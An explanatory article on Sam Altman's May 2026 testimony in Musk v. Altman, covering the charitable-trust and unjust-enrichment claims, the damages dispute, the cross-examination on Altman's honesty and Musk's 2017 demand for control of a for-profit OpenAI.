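# Sam Altman's testimony in Musk v. Altman: his answer to the attacks on his leadership of OpenAI

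## The lawsuit and the trial in which Altman testified

*Musk v. Altman* was a civil lawsuit over the direction of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and helped to found OpenAI, accused its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a business and enriching themselves. The case went to trial before a federal jury in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026, and Altman testified on 12 May. By then the jurors had heard former colleagues testify that he was dishonest, so he spent much of his time on the stand defending his conduct.

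### The people and the dates

OpenAI's founders included Musk, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, a researcher who left Google to become its chief scientist. They wanted someone other than Google to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the presiding judge, of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, set out much of the company's history in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the January 2026 ruling that sent the case to trial. The parties agreed on most of that history.

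- December 2015: The founders set up OpenAI as a nonprofit, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs. Musk gave about $38 million over the following years, including $12.7 million for office rent, which he went on paying until September 2020.
- 2017: The founders concluded that donations would not pay for AGI, and fell out over a possible for-profit arm and who would control it.
- 20 February 2018: Musk resigned from the board.
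- March 2019: OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary with a profit cap, a limit on investors' returns above which any excess would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and $2 billion more in 2021.
- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT. Two months later Microsoft agreed to put in another $10 billion.
- 2023: Musk founded a rival AI company, xAI. In November OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive, and he was back five days later.
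- August 2024: Musk sued in federal court, some months after a first suit in a California state court.
- 28 October 2025: OpenAI completed a restructuring that created OpenAI Group PBC. A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds a stake in the company and appoints its board.

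Musk brought the federal suit more than six years after he left the board and more than five years after the for-profit subsidiary was created. OpenAI made that delay one of its main defences.

### The claims

Musk's complaint originally contained 26 claims. Four remained against OpenAI in early April 2026, and Musk dropped the two for fraud on the eve of trial, as Mekelburg and Burnson (2026) reported in *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*. The other two were for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

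Breach of charitable trust is the claim that someone took assets given for a charitable purpose and used them for something else. Under California law, a charitable trust requires a donor's intention to create one, property for it to hold, and a charitable purpose. OpenAI argued that Musk had never tied his gifts to a specific purpose and that a donor has no right to sue, especially one who had given partly through donor-advised funds, accounts in which the sponsor takes ownership of the money. Gonzalez Rogers held that a donor who creates a charitable trust may sue to enforce it, but she left the question of whether this trust existed for trial. In March 2025, when she refused to block the restructuring in advance, she had written that whether a trust existed "remains a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

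Unjust enrichment is the claim that a defendant kept a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else. Musk accused Microsoft only of aiding and abetting the breach of charitable trust, so a verdict clearing OpenAI would also clear Microsoft.

### What Musk asked for

News outlets' figures for the money at stake ranged from $130 billion to $180 billion, but the court never set one. The closest thing to one is the range that Musk's side filed in January 2026, reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *The Trial of the Century* (2026): $65.50 billion to $109.43 billion from OpenAI, and $13.30 billion to $25.06 billion from Microsoft. The upper ends add up to $134.49 billion, which is presumably the source of the $134 billion in Mekelburg and Burnson's article and the "more than $130 billion" in a CNN report carried by Wang (2026) in *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Ruwitch (2026) reported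 up to $150 billion for NPR in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, and SiliconANGLE (2026) repeated a CNBC figure of up to $180 billion, but neither total matches the filing.

The January numbers came from Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan. To calculate OpenAI's part, he multiplied the current value of the for-profit company by the nonprofit's share, then by the portion he credited to Musk, 50 to 75 percent. The result depends mostly on that last step, which rests on judgement. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) lists what Wazzan relied on: Musk's share of the early funding, the stake he had proposed for himself in 2017, the stake he now holds in xAI, and his nonfinancial contributions. Gonzalez Rogers allowed the testimony but added that whether she agreed with Wazzan was not the issue.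 She found his method sound enough for jurors to hear, which is a much lower standard than finding it correct.

Three weeks before trial, Musk changed his request. In *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, Musk (2026) named no sum and renounced any money for himself. He wanted all "ill-gotten gains" returned to the charity, including the equity that Altman and Brockman had acquired. He asked the judge to remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, remove both men as officers of the company, and undo the 2025 restructuring. He also asked that OpenAI be made to honour its founding commitments to safety and open research under the court's continuing supervision.

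OpenAI (2026) called this a "legal ambush" in a reply filed three days later. Its lawyers pointed out that in January Musk had wanted the money for himself, paid by the nonprofit he now proposed to rescue. They also argued that under California law only a director, a minimum number of members or the Attorney General can seek a director's removal, and Musk was none of these. OpenAI seems to have had the stronger argument on that point, since the California Attorney General had brought both of the removal cases that Musk cited.

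The two sides were still arguing over who would get the money on the last day in front of the jury. In his closing argument, Musk's trial lawyer, Steven Molo, told jurors that "we are not asking for money". According to *Live updates*, a running log from the courthouse by the local television station KTVU, the judge told him to retract the statement or drop the claim for billions of dollars. She then instructed the jury that Musk was seeking damages, though the verdict form would not ask about them.

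### Why the case turned on credibility

Musk had no written contract. At a hearing in February 2025, Gonzalez Rogers asked why anyone would put tens of millions of dollars into OpenAI without one, and Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, answered that the relationship with Altman was "built on trust" (Fortune, 2025). So Musk had to prove the terms of his gifts from emails and people's memories, and the emails could support either side. Altman had written to him in September 2017 that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure". That helps Musk if it was a promise, but it proves little if it was one remark in a long negotiation in which Musk also discussed a for-profit company.

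The dispute was about donations that had ended in 2020, but Musk's lawyers used Altman's removal in 2023 to suggest that a man who misled his own board might well have misled a donor. The removal has no direct bearing on what Altman told Musk six years earlier. The inference is fair for a jury to consider, but it depends on the former colleagues being right about him.

Musk, like Altman, faced questions about his honesty. He owned a competitor of OpenAI, and the judge wrote in her second pretrial order that his "credibility and potential financial incentives are directly at issue". The same order excluded two outside reviews that OpenAI might have relied on. Its witnesses could mention that the company had negotiated with the attorneys general of California and Delaware over the restructuring, but could not tell jurors that neither had objected. They could say that OpenAI consulted lawyers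 about Altman's dismissal, but not that a prominent law firm, WilmerHale, had conducted an independent investigation. In both instances the judge wanted to avoid a trial within the trial. Her rulings left jurors more dependent on the witnesses in front of them.

On 11 May, the day before Altman took the stand, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that two weeks of testimony had produced no conclusive document. It quoted Gonzalez Rogers as saying that the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe".

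### The judge and the jury

The jury had nine members and no alternates. *Pretrial Order No. 1* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gave Musk and the OpenAI defendants 24 hours each to present their cases and Microsoft eight. Judge Gonzalez Rogers planned a single trial at that stage, but a month later she proposed trying liability first and remedies afterwards, with an advisory jury. All the parties agreed on 16 April, according to *OpenAI, Musk OK With Bifurcated Trial And Advisory Jury* (Berg, 2026). The jury would give a verdict on liability, which the judge could adopt or reject, and only she could order Altman's removal.

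On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued after the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim, had run out on both counts. That finding decided the case, and MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026) noted that jurors answered only two of the eight questions on their form. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding the same day and dismissed the claims. Michigan Public (2026) quoted her as saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding. Neither she nor the jury ruled on whether Altman had told the truth.

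### Altman's day in court

Musk testified first, from 28 to 30 April. Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, followed him, and Musk's lawyers questioned Brockman on 4 and 5 May. Jurors also watched depositions, sworn testimony that lawyers had recorded on video before the trial, and the judge told them to treat it exactly like live testimony. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member and the mother of four of Musk's children, also appeared. The sharpest criticism of Altman came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, and from Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had sat on the board that removed him.

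Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified on 11 May, followed by Sutskever. Sutskever told the jury that he had spent months collecting evidence of what he saw as a pattern of deception by Altman. He also said that nobody had ever promised that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. His testimony thus hurt both Altman's reputation and Musk's legal claim. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, testified next and finished the following morning.

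Musk's side had decided not to call Altman, so he testified as a defence witness and OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, questioned him first. Altman took the oath shortly before nine. Savitt began the direct examination by asking for his response to the charge of "stealing a charity". Molo cross-examined Altman for Musk from about 10:50 until about 12:40, and first asked whether he was completely trustworthy. Microsoft's lawyer then asked, among other things, what rights Microsoft would have to AGI. Savitt returned for redirect examination, a chance to repair any damage done in cross-examination.

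Altman's appearance lasted about four hours, including breaks. Later that day, the jury heard from Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member and AI safety researcher, and watched a video of Musk's former chief of staff, Sam Teller, who said he had not heard of any conditions on Musk's donations. Both sides rested on 13 May, and closing arguments followed on 14 May.

### What the record consists of

Court reporters transcribed the testimony, but there seems to be no free public copy of the 12 May transcript, on the docket (number 4:24-cv-04722) or elsewhere. The judge ordered the lawyers to make each day's admitted exhibits public by 3 p.m., so the emails and other documents are easier to verify than the spoken answers. The public could hear Altman testify on a live audio stream, which ran from 4 May with no video and a strict ban on recording, according to the *Musk v. Altman trial* notice from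 the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Musk testified before the stream began.

Altman's testimony therefore survives mainly in journalists' notes, which differ. Ruwitch quotes him as saying "Mr. Musk did try to kill it", while California Insider gives a longer retort that starts by conceding that "you can't steal it". In KTVU's log he speaks of having created one of the world's largest "charities", but in California Insider's account the word is "nonprofits". Differences this small rarely change the meaning, but they show that quotations from the stand may be very close to what was said without being exact.

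Lawyers' questions require more caution. In one question, Molo said that McCauley had accused Altman of creating a "toxic culture of lying", and Altman replied that he was not aware of it "in those words". Gonzalez Rogers reminded jurors that day that a lawyer's statement in a question is not a fact. Where Molo summarized what earlier witnesses had said, the evidence is their testimony, not his summary.

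## The case for and the case against Altman's leadership, as put to the jury

Altman testified largely about what Musk had wanted from OpenAI and why Musk had sued, while Musk's lawyers focused mainly on whether Altman could be believed. Because the two cases overlapped only partly, a juror could accept much of one without rejecting the other.

### Altman's case

Put as an argument, it ran roughly like this:

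1. OpenAI needed far more money than donors would give, and Musk agreed with the other founders that a for-profit company could raise it.
2. Musk wanted to control that company. Nobody promised him that there would never be one.
3. When his co-founders refused him control, he stopped giving money and left.
4. Those who stayed built a company whose success made the nonprofit one of the richest charities in the world.
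5. Musk went to court only after that success, when he had a competing company of his own.

So nobody stole a charity, and the lawsuit was a rival's attack.

Altman answered Savitt's opening question about "stealing a charity" by pointing to the charity's size. He said he found it difficult "to even wrap my head around that framing", given what he and his colleagues had built. According to WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*, he put the nonprofit's stake in the company at more than $200 billion and said that nothing else he could have done would have brought in that much. This answers a charge of ordinary theft, which would have left the charity poorer. But Musk's legal claim was about the misuse of charitable assets, and a charity can become very rich while the people running it divert it from its purpose.

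Altman's testimony about the for-profit had stronger support. When Savitt asked whether Musk had opposed the plan, Altman replied, "Quite the opposite." He also said Musk had wanted a majority stake (Hairsine, 2026, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*). According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), a local news site, Altman testified that neither he nor the other founders had promised Musk to avoid a for-profit in future. Brockman had told jurors much the same a week earlier. KTVU reported that Musk himself agreed he remembered being open to a for-profit arm, after the judge had pressed him several times for a yes or no.

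Altman's account of Musk's departure is harder to check. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, report that Altman said Musk did not want to be associated with something he could not control and did not expect to succeed. Altman also said that Musk left OpenAI running "on a shoestring" when he suspended his quarterly gifts of $5 million. OpenAI set out to raise $100 million in 2018 and got just under $50 million.

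According to The Mendocino Voice, Altman said Musk cut off the money because he did not get his way. The dates don't fit this explanation well. Savitt, questioning Musk in April, said the quarterly gifts ended in May 2017, but the founders didn't negotiate over control until August and September. Musk may, however, have made the last payment in May and decided later to withhold the next one.

Altman also testified that he had told Musk about the planned for-profit. He described a 2018 meeting with Musk and Shivon Zilis, then an adviser to both sides, about raising money for it. He called it a "good-vibes meeting" that went on late into the night, with Musk showing the others memes on his phone. Altman then emailed Musk the term sheet, which set out the conditions for investors. Musk testified that he had not read it. According to Altman, Musk raised no objection to the plan but declined to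 invest because he no longer put money into startups he did not control.

If this is right, it hurts Musk's case badly, since a man who received the plan in 2018 can hardly say it was hidden from him. It also supports OpenAI's defence that he sued too late. Molo responded by asking about terms of the Microsoft deal that OpenAI and Microsoft had negotiated after 2020, none of which appeared in the 2018 document. Lopatto wrote that this was a poor use of his time. But the questions had some merit, because knowing in 2018 about a for-profit with a cap on returns is different from knowing what OpenAI would later agree with Microsoft.

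### Altman's account of Musk's motives

Jurors had to disregard one of Altman's bluntest remarks about Musk. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report that he described OpenAI's large charity and then added that Musk "did try to kill it, I guess twice". Musk's lawyer objected, and Gonzalez Rogers struck the remark from the record. According to Ruwitch, Altman's examples were that Musk had launched xAI, tried to poach OpenAI's staff and engaged in "business interference".

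Altman conveyed much of the substance through other testimony. He said that after Musk announced xAI in 2023, there were "a lot of efforts to recruit our employees" and "negative tactics" against OpenAI. Musk's lawyers objected to this too, with less success. Altman also recalled asking Zilis in 2020 how to deal with Musk so that he "wouldn't bash us on Twitter as much".

Altman was warmer about Musk when Savitt returned to motive on redirect. He said he was grateful for Musk's early contributions and guidance. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that he called Musk a "critical contributor" whom he had "respected hugely". He then said that Musk had "abandoned" his co-founders and that they were "kind of, left for dead", according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026). He attributed Musk's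 later attacks to jealousy of OpenAI's success.

Altman's gratitude probably made the accusation of jealousy sound less spiteful. It was also a change of tone, since he had said publicly in 2025 that he did not think Musk was "a happy person". But it also lent support to Musk's damages claim. Musk's expert had credited him with at least half of the value of the nonprofit's share, and Altman was now agreeing that Musk's help had been critical.

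Reports differ on what the jealousy was supposed to explain: Ortutay and O'Brien connect it with Musk's departure, while KTVU, Bloomberg and Daily Journal connect it with his later criticism of the company. The second version makes more sense, because Altman also testified that Musk left expecting OpenAI to fail, and people seldom envy a project they expect to fail. In either version Altman was guessing, since he could testify to what Musk did and said but had no direct knowledge of his motives.

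The best evidence for his theory is xAI. Sarah Eddy, who gave part of OpenAI's closing argument, asked jurors why Musk had set up xAI as a for-profit if he really believed that AGI had to come from a nonprofit with open technology. Musk had already conceded under cross-examination that for-profit AI companies, including xAI, create a safety risk.

Musk could answer that nobody gave charitable donations to xAI, and that it is consistent to think people may build AI for profit but may not use a charity's assets to do it. He drew that distinction long before the lawsuit, in an email telling his co-founders either to start something of their own or to continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. His lawyers showed the email to Brockman on the stand. It makes Musk look less hypocritical about xAI, but it doesn't show that his motives for suing were pure.

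### The takeover bid of February 2025

A more awkward fact for Musk was that in February 2025, six months after he filed the federal suit, a consortium led by xAI offered to buy the OpenAI nonprofit's assets for $97.4 billion. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, told the jury that the offer had surprised him. Hairsine quotes him as saying that a bid for the nonprofit by "a group of for-profit investors" had "felt contradictory to the spirit of the lawsuit".

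In March, Musk asked Gonzalez Rogers to exclude evidence about the bid, xAI's business and xAI's chatbot, Grok. She mostly refused, writing in the second pretrial order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California that his involvement in xAI was "highly relevant". At the hearing, she said Musk was asking for billions of dollars that he could use to compete with OpenAI, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's motives fair game in upcoming OpenAI trial, judge says* (2026). He had not yet said he wanted the money to go to the charity.

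The lawyers were apparently still arguing over how much jurors should hear about the bid when Musk testified. *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* (Atkins, 2026) reports that on 30 April, Musk's lawyers failed to object to a document during his cross-examination. This "opened the door", which in legal terms means that they had let the subject in and lost the right to stop the other side from exploring it. The judge halted the trial to deal with the consequences.

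If Musk's bid had succeeded, a commercial group led by him would have owned what he was suing to keep in charitable hands. That is hard to reconcile with the view that a for-profit must never take over the charity's assets. More innocently, Musk may have believed that a sale was coming anyway and wanted the charity to get a proper price. The charity would have received the $97.4 billion, and an outside offer makes it harder for insiders to take the same assets for less. This motive would explain an offer, but it doesn't fully explain why the buyer had to be his own company. Taylor's criticism seems fair, although the bid has little bearing on what Altman told Musk in 2017.

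### Musk's case

Musk's lawyers also had a coherent argument:

1. Musk gave OpenAI money, his name and his connections because it was a charity.
2. He would accept a for-profit arm only if it served that charity.
3. Having no written contract, he relied on its leaders to be candid with him.
4. People who worked closely with Altman swore that he was not candid with them.
5. The for-profit then outgrew the charity, and its leaders and investors stood to become very rich.

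Jurors should therefore doubt Altman's word that he had promised nothing, and a court should not leave a charity in his hands.

The argument about the for-profit arm weakens Altman's testimony most. Musk testified that a for-profit arm broke no promise so long as it was "in service to the non-profit", according to KTVU. Molo repeated this in his closing argument and compared OpenAI to a large university endowment. He said the people who manage the money at Stanford or Berkeley earn good salaries but would earn more at a hedge fund, and that they stay partly to serve the mission. At OpenAI, he said, this was "completely flipped on its head". On this view, Altman's "Quite the opposite" was true but did not answer the objection, because Musk could support one kind of for-profit and object to another.

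Musk used the same reasoning to explain why he had waited. He testified that he had not considered Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 investments a breach, and that suspecting someone might steal your car is different from seeing them do it. By his account, the nonprofit "had been looted in 2023".

Most of the evidence about Altman's honesty came from people other than Musk. The main exception was an exchange of texts in October 2022 about Microsoft's coming $10 billion investment. Musk called the deal a "bait and switch", and Altman replied, "I agree this feels bad". Altman told the jury that he had only been trying to calm Musk down, because Musk "would get very upset" when OpenAI did well. Molo pointed out that Altman had then offered Musk equity in the company and asked, "You offered him a bribe?", over an objection.

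Agreeing that something feels bad falls well short of admitting a broken promise, and people offer equity to placate former partners for many reasons. But Altman's explanation also had a drawback. At another point in the cross-examination, Molo asked him whether he was someone who tells people what he thinks they want to hear, true or not, and Altman's description of his own text to Musk came close to that.

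Altman's credibility mattered both to whether he had made the promise Musk alleged and to whether he should be removed as a remedy. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won’t Shake Musk’s Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026) reported that, at a hearing in January 2026, Gonzalez Rogers said a jury had to decide whether Altman had promised Musk, when they founded OpenAI, that it would not convert into a for-profit. Evidence that Altman had misled OpenAI's board was also highly relevant to whether he should run a charity. But the judge would decide whether to remove him, so some of the most damaging testimony bore mainly on a question that was not for the jury.

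### The cross-examination

Molo asked Altman, "Are you completely trustworthy?" Altman said, "I believe so." Molo asked whether he didn't know, and Altman replied, "I'll just amend my answer to yes."

The Ringer's *Do You Always Tell the Truth?* (2026) gives the fullest account of the next few minutes. Molo asked whether the jury should believe Altman's testimony. Altman said he thought that was up to them, though he believed so, and when Molo pressed him, he declined to tell jurors what to think. Molo then asked whether he always told the truth. Altman said he was a truthful person. Molo repeated the question, and Altman said he was sure there had been some time in his life when he had not.

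Molo then asked about Altman's business dealings, and Altman denied telling lies to advance his business interests. When Molo asked whether he had misled people he did business with, Altman answered, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Molo replied that he had not asked what Altman believed. Altman said, "I do not think so," and added that he could not answer for what those people would think. Finally, Molo asked whether business associates had repeatedly called him a liar, and Altman said, "I have heard people say that."

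These questions have no good answer, because hardly anyone is completely trustworthy and nobody always tells the truth. A plain yes is implausible, and a no makes headlines. Altman's admission that he had sometimes been untruthful was probably his most believable reply. His least convincing was changing "I believe so" to "yes", because he went from a modest answer to an absolute one under very light pressure, then had to retreat from it within about a minute. Still, the exchange tested his composure more than it provided evidence, and jurors learned nothing about OpenAI from it.

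Molo then listed Altman's accusers. He began with Sutskever, who had told the board in 2023 of a pattern of lying, and went on to Murati, Toner and McCauley. The jury had heard testimony from all four. He also named Dario and Daniela Amodei, the siblings who left OpenAI and co-founded its competitor Anthropic. He then turned to Loopt, a location-sharing startup that Altman had run some fifteen years earlier. According to The Ringer, Molo said that colleagues there had twice tried to push Altman out for "deceptive behavior". WIRED reported a further allegation that Altman had lied about how many people used Loopt each day. Molo also suggested that Altman had misled the Senate in 2023 about his financial interest in OpenAI.

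Altman mostly declined to engage. He said that he disagreed with the descriptions, that he was unaware of some of the accusations, and that he would like Molo to show him the testimony. Harrison Dupré reports in *Sam Altman Faces Nightmare Questions in Cross-Examination* that he said he did "not hear" what McCauley had said. His fullest answer was that there had clearly been "a breakdown of trust between me and the board". WIRED considered this evasive, while Lopatto thought he seemed confused and hurt, and noted how softly he spoke. Asking to see the testimony is sensible when a hostile lawyer is summarising it, but it is less impressive as a response to Sutskever and Murati, who had worked with him for years and whose evidence his own lawyers had followed closely.

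Molo's sharpest point concerned Altman's testimony that same morning that Musk had tried to fold OpenAI into Tesla. Molo accused him of lying and produced his deposition, in which, as Lopatto described it, Altman had said he was not sure one way or the other. Altman asked to scroll up for context, and Molo refused. A juror smiled. Altman's shift from unsure before the trial to certain during it was a real problem for him, and this was the only charge of dishonesty about something he had told these jurors. But he was probably right about what Musk had tried to do, since OpenAI's lawyers had already shown the jury emails in which Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla.

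Molo also produced a message from the 2017 negotiations in which Brockman and Sutskever told Altman that they had not been able to trust his judgement during the talks. They asked whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it related to his "political goals". Altman explained that he had been thinking of running for governor of California. Because the message was written during the negotiations and Brockman was Altman's co-defendant, nobody could dismiss it as a grudge left over from 2023. However, Brockman and Sutskever were questioning Altman's judgement and ambition, and did not accuse him of lying to Musk.

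### The objections to Molo's questions

After going through the list of accusers, Molo brought up a profile of Altman by Ronan Farrow, which The New Yorker had published in April 2026 with a headline about whether Altman could be trusted. OpenAI's lawyers objected as Molo began to say that the article "basically calls you dishonest". Tech Brew, a business newsletter, reported that the judge quickly shut the subject down.

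The news reports do not give her reasons, but she had ruled on a similar question in March. Musk wanted to use testimony in which McCauley responded to a Wall Street Journal article about Altman's removal. Gonzalez Rogers excluded it as hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. OpenAI could not question the article's author, who was not a witness. The judge did allow questions about an article in The Economist that Toner and McCauley had written themselves, because both were giving evidence. By that standard, the New Yorker profile was inadmissible too, however good its reporting was.

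By then Molo had spent more than ten minutes on people who had called Altman dishonest, and Gonzalez Rogers told him he had made his point. She evidently did not think the whole line of questioning improper, since she had not stopped it sooner. Daily Journal reports that when he named more people and government bodies, she reminded jurors that "lawyers' questions are not evidence". The reminder mattered because only some of the claims were backed by testimony. Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had testified under oath, so jurors could weigh what they said. For the claims about the Amodeis and Loopt, jurors seem to have had little to go on beyond Molo's questions and Altman's refusal to agree with them.

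Savitt also took OpenAI's complaint to reporters that afternoon, calling the cross-examination "character assassination" and comparing Molo's manner to a rabid dog's. His team filed a brief accusing Molo of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations". Tech Brew mentions the brief in one sentence and reports no ruling on it. "Unsubstantiated" describes the Loopt stories and the magazine profile fairly well, but not the sworn testimony of four former colleagues.

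Molo continued the attack in his closing argument on 14 May. He asked jurors to imagine a wooden footbridge over a gorge, and a woman beside it who assures them that it rests on "Sam Altman's version of the truth". He then asked whether they would walk across it.

### What each case could prove

At the start of the trial, Gonzalez Rogers had told jurors that if a witness said something untrue, they could disregard all of that witness's testimony or reject only the untrue statement. Molo needed them to disregard all of Altman's. American evidence law also helped him, because it lets a lawyer attack the truthfulness of anyone who testifies, though a lawyer generally cannot use someone's character to prove that he acted in keeping with it on a particular occasion. The accusations against Altman were therefore a legitimate reason to doubt his account of 2017, but a poor way to prove what he did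 that year.

Jurors who believed every former colleague might have given no weight to Altman's statement that he had made no promise. But Musk had to prove that there was a promise, or at least a charitable purpose attached to his gifts, and rejecting Altman's denial would not prove either. The jury would still have needed to believe Musk, who had credibility problems of his own. He had claimed in 2023 to have given OpenAI $100 million, when the true figure was $38 million, and told the court, "I was mistaken." Jurors would also have had to discount Brockman, who testified that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, and Musk's former chief of staff, who had heard of no conditions on the gifts. Sutskever would have been the hardest to discount, because he had accused Altman and yet also denied that there was any such promise.

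The weakness in Altman's case is that Musk's ambitions do not show that Altman was candid with him or with anyone else. If Musk wanted to run a for-profit OpenAI himself, it is harder to believe that he gave his money on the understanding that there would never be one, but the two men could still have misled each other while competing for the same job. Musk's jealousy would not be a defence either, because a plaintiff who sues out of spite can still be right. His motives mattered mainly as a reason to doubt his memory and as an explanation for why he sued in 2024 and not years earlier.

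Reporters who thought Molo had done well made a similar distinction. WIRED called the cross-examination a "much needed win" for Musk but found little in the day's evidence to fill the gaps in his legal case. Harrison Dupré left open whether Altman's trustworthiness had any bearing on the claim. It had some bearing, but less than one would expect from the time Molo spent on it.

A fair judgement of Altman's leadership depends on five narrower disputes:

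- whether Musk demanded lasting control of OpenAI in 2017
- whether Musk's management harmed OpenAI's researchers
- why the board removed Altman in 2023
- whether OpenAI's structure still serves the charity
- whether Altman's private investments conflicted with his role

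## Did Musk demand lasting control of OpenAI in 2017?

Musk asked for control of the for-profit company that OpenAI's founders discussed in 2017, as he told the jury. He and Altman disagree about how long he meant to keep it. Altman testified that Musk called his control temporary but would not put that in a contract. Musk testified that his control would have shrunk quickly as the company took on investors. This dispute has more written evidence than most of the others because the founders negotiated partly by email and Brockman kept notes.

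### How the talks began

Altman traced the talks to OpenAI's success at the video game Dota 2. On 11 August 2017, its software beat some of the world's best players in one-on-one matches. In an email that night, Musk called the win "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step. Altman told jurors that the result made the founders realise they needed far more computing power, and therefore far more money.

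They had been worrying about this since early summer. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) includes many of the founders' emails. In one from June 2017, Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs, the chips that train AI systems, within a month or two. In July he estimated that the next expansion would cost up to $18 million over a year, and that OpenAI could eventually build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. Musk's gifts of $5 million a quarter would have just covered the expansion if he had kept making them, but $10 billion was 500 times what he gave in a year.

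Musk had doubted the nonprofit form from the start. In November 2015 he suggested to Altman that OpenAI be an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it. In 2016 Musk wrote to a colleague at his company Neuralink that choosing a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move", according to *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026).

The founders considered many structures in August and September 2017. Shivon Zilis, who passed messages between Musk and the others, testified that some of the ideas were crazy and that the four founders never all agreed on any of them (Local News Matters, 2026). One idea was to merge with Cerebras, an AI chip startup. Another was what they called a "B-corp", a company with a public purpose written into its charter. Musk said on a call that September that he had never heard of a B-corp until Altman brought it up, so Altman was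 also suggesting for-profit structures.

Musk's lawyers later quoted the notes of that call in a court filing to show that he wanted OpenAI to remain "essentially" philanthropic. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) then gave the longer passage, in which Musk asked how to "transition from non-profit to something" that was essentially philanthropic but took the form of a company. The omitted words change the meaning in OpenAI's favor, though Musk added that the nonprofit should still exist in some form.

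### What Altman told the jury

Altman said that Musk felt he needed "total control over it initially" if they were going to form a for-profit. He recalled that Musk first proposed taking 90 percent of the equity. The figure later came down, "but it always was a majority", as quoted in Arab News' *Musk ‘wanted 90 percent’ of OpenAI, Altman tells feisty tech titan trial* (2026). Altman thought this undervalued his colleagues' work. He accepted that Musk offered a lot of money and a famous name, but told jurors he "really wanted to stand up for Greg and Ilya", according to Bloomberg.

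Altman objected mainly on principle. He said the founders had started OpenAI partly because they did not think any one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". By that principle, even temporary control would be a problem. Sutskever had written to Musk in July that there might be a real chance of AGI within as little as four years, so AGI could have been developed during even a few years of initial control.

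Altman also did not believe that Musk's control would be temporary. The clearest reason in reports of his testimony is that Musk would not commit to this in writing, which Altman said had made him "very uncomfortable". According to Ortutay and O'Brien, he also described Musk as someone who trusted only himself to make decisions that looked wrong to others but would turn out to be right. Such a person may sincerely plan to step back but never feel that the time is right. Altman had also run the startup incubator Y Combinator, so he was well placed to know how founders behave once they have control.

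Musk's refusal to sign is suspicious, but it has a more innocent explanation. By OpenAI's own account, Musk said he needed full control because he had been "burned by not having it in the past". Someone with that history might intend to give up control but not want to commit to a date.

### The terms Musk proposed

Musk agreed with much of this. Ortutay reports in *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI’s beginnings in trial* that Musk acknowledged seeking a majority stake and four of seven board seats. He said both would have been diluted as OpenAI took on more shareholders, and compared this to Tesla, where his stake has fallen to about 15 percent. The comparison doesn't help him much, because he still runs Tesla despite his smaller stake.

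Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) has him choosing four members of a board of 12, not seven. Both figures fit an email that Musk sent to Sutskever, with a copy to Brockman, at 12:40 a.m. on 13 September 2017. There seems to be no public term sheet from that year. The one that Altman sent Musk in 2018 was for a later for-profit, so this email is the closest thing to a written statement of the terms. Musk proposed that:

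- Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have one seat each, elected by the ordinary shareholders.
- The first round of investors, mostly Musk himself, would appoint four directors.
- The board would grow to 12 and probably to 16, as new investors and independent directors joined.
- Nobody could join the board or be removed from it unless all but one of the existing directors agreed.

Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". His four seats would have been 57 percent of a board of seven, 33 percent of a board of 12 and 25 percent of a board of 16. He called 25 percent his "min comfort level". These statements are good evidence for his version because he wrote them long before any lawsuit.

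The rule about new directors would have let Musk keep control for as long as he liked without breaking any of the terms. On a board of seven, adding an eighth member would have required six votes, so any two of Musk's four appointees could have blocked the addition and preserved his majority. Even on a board of 16, two of his appointees could have blocked every new director and every removal. Any two of the other founders would have had the same veto, but they could only have used it to preserve a board that he already controlled.

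Musk probably did not plan this. He told Sutskever that he was "super tired" and did not want to overcomplicate things. He also wrote that if everyone else they invited onto the board turned out to be against them, "we should probably lose". But the rules he wrote would have bound the founders whatever he intended.

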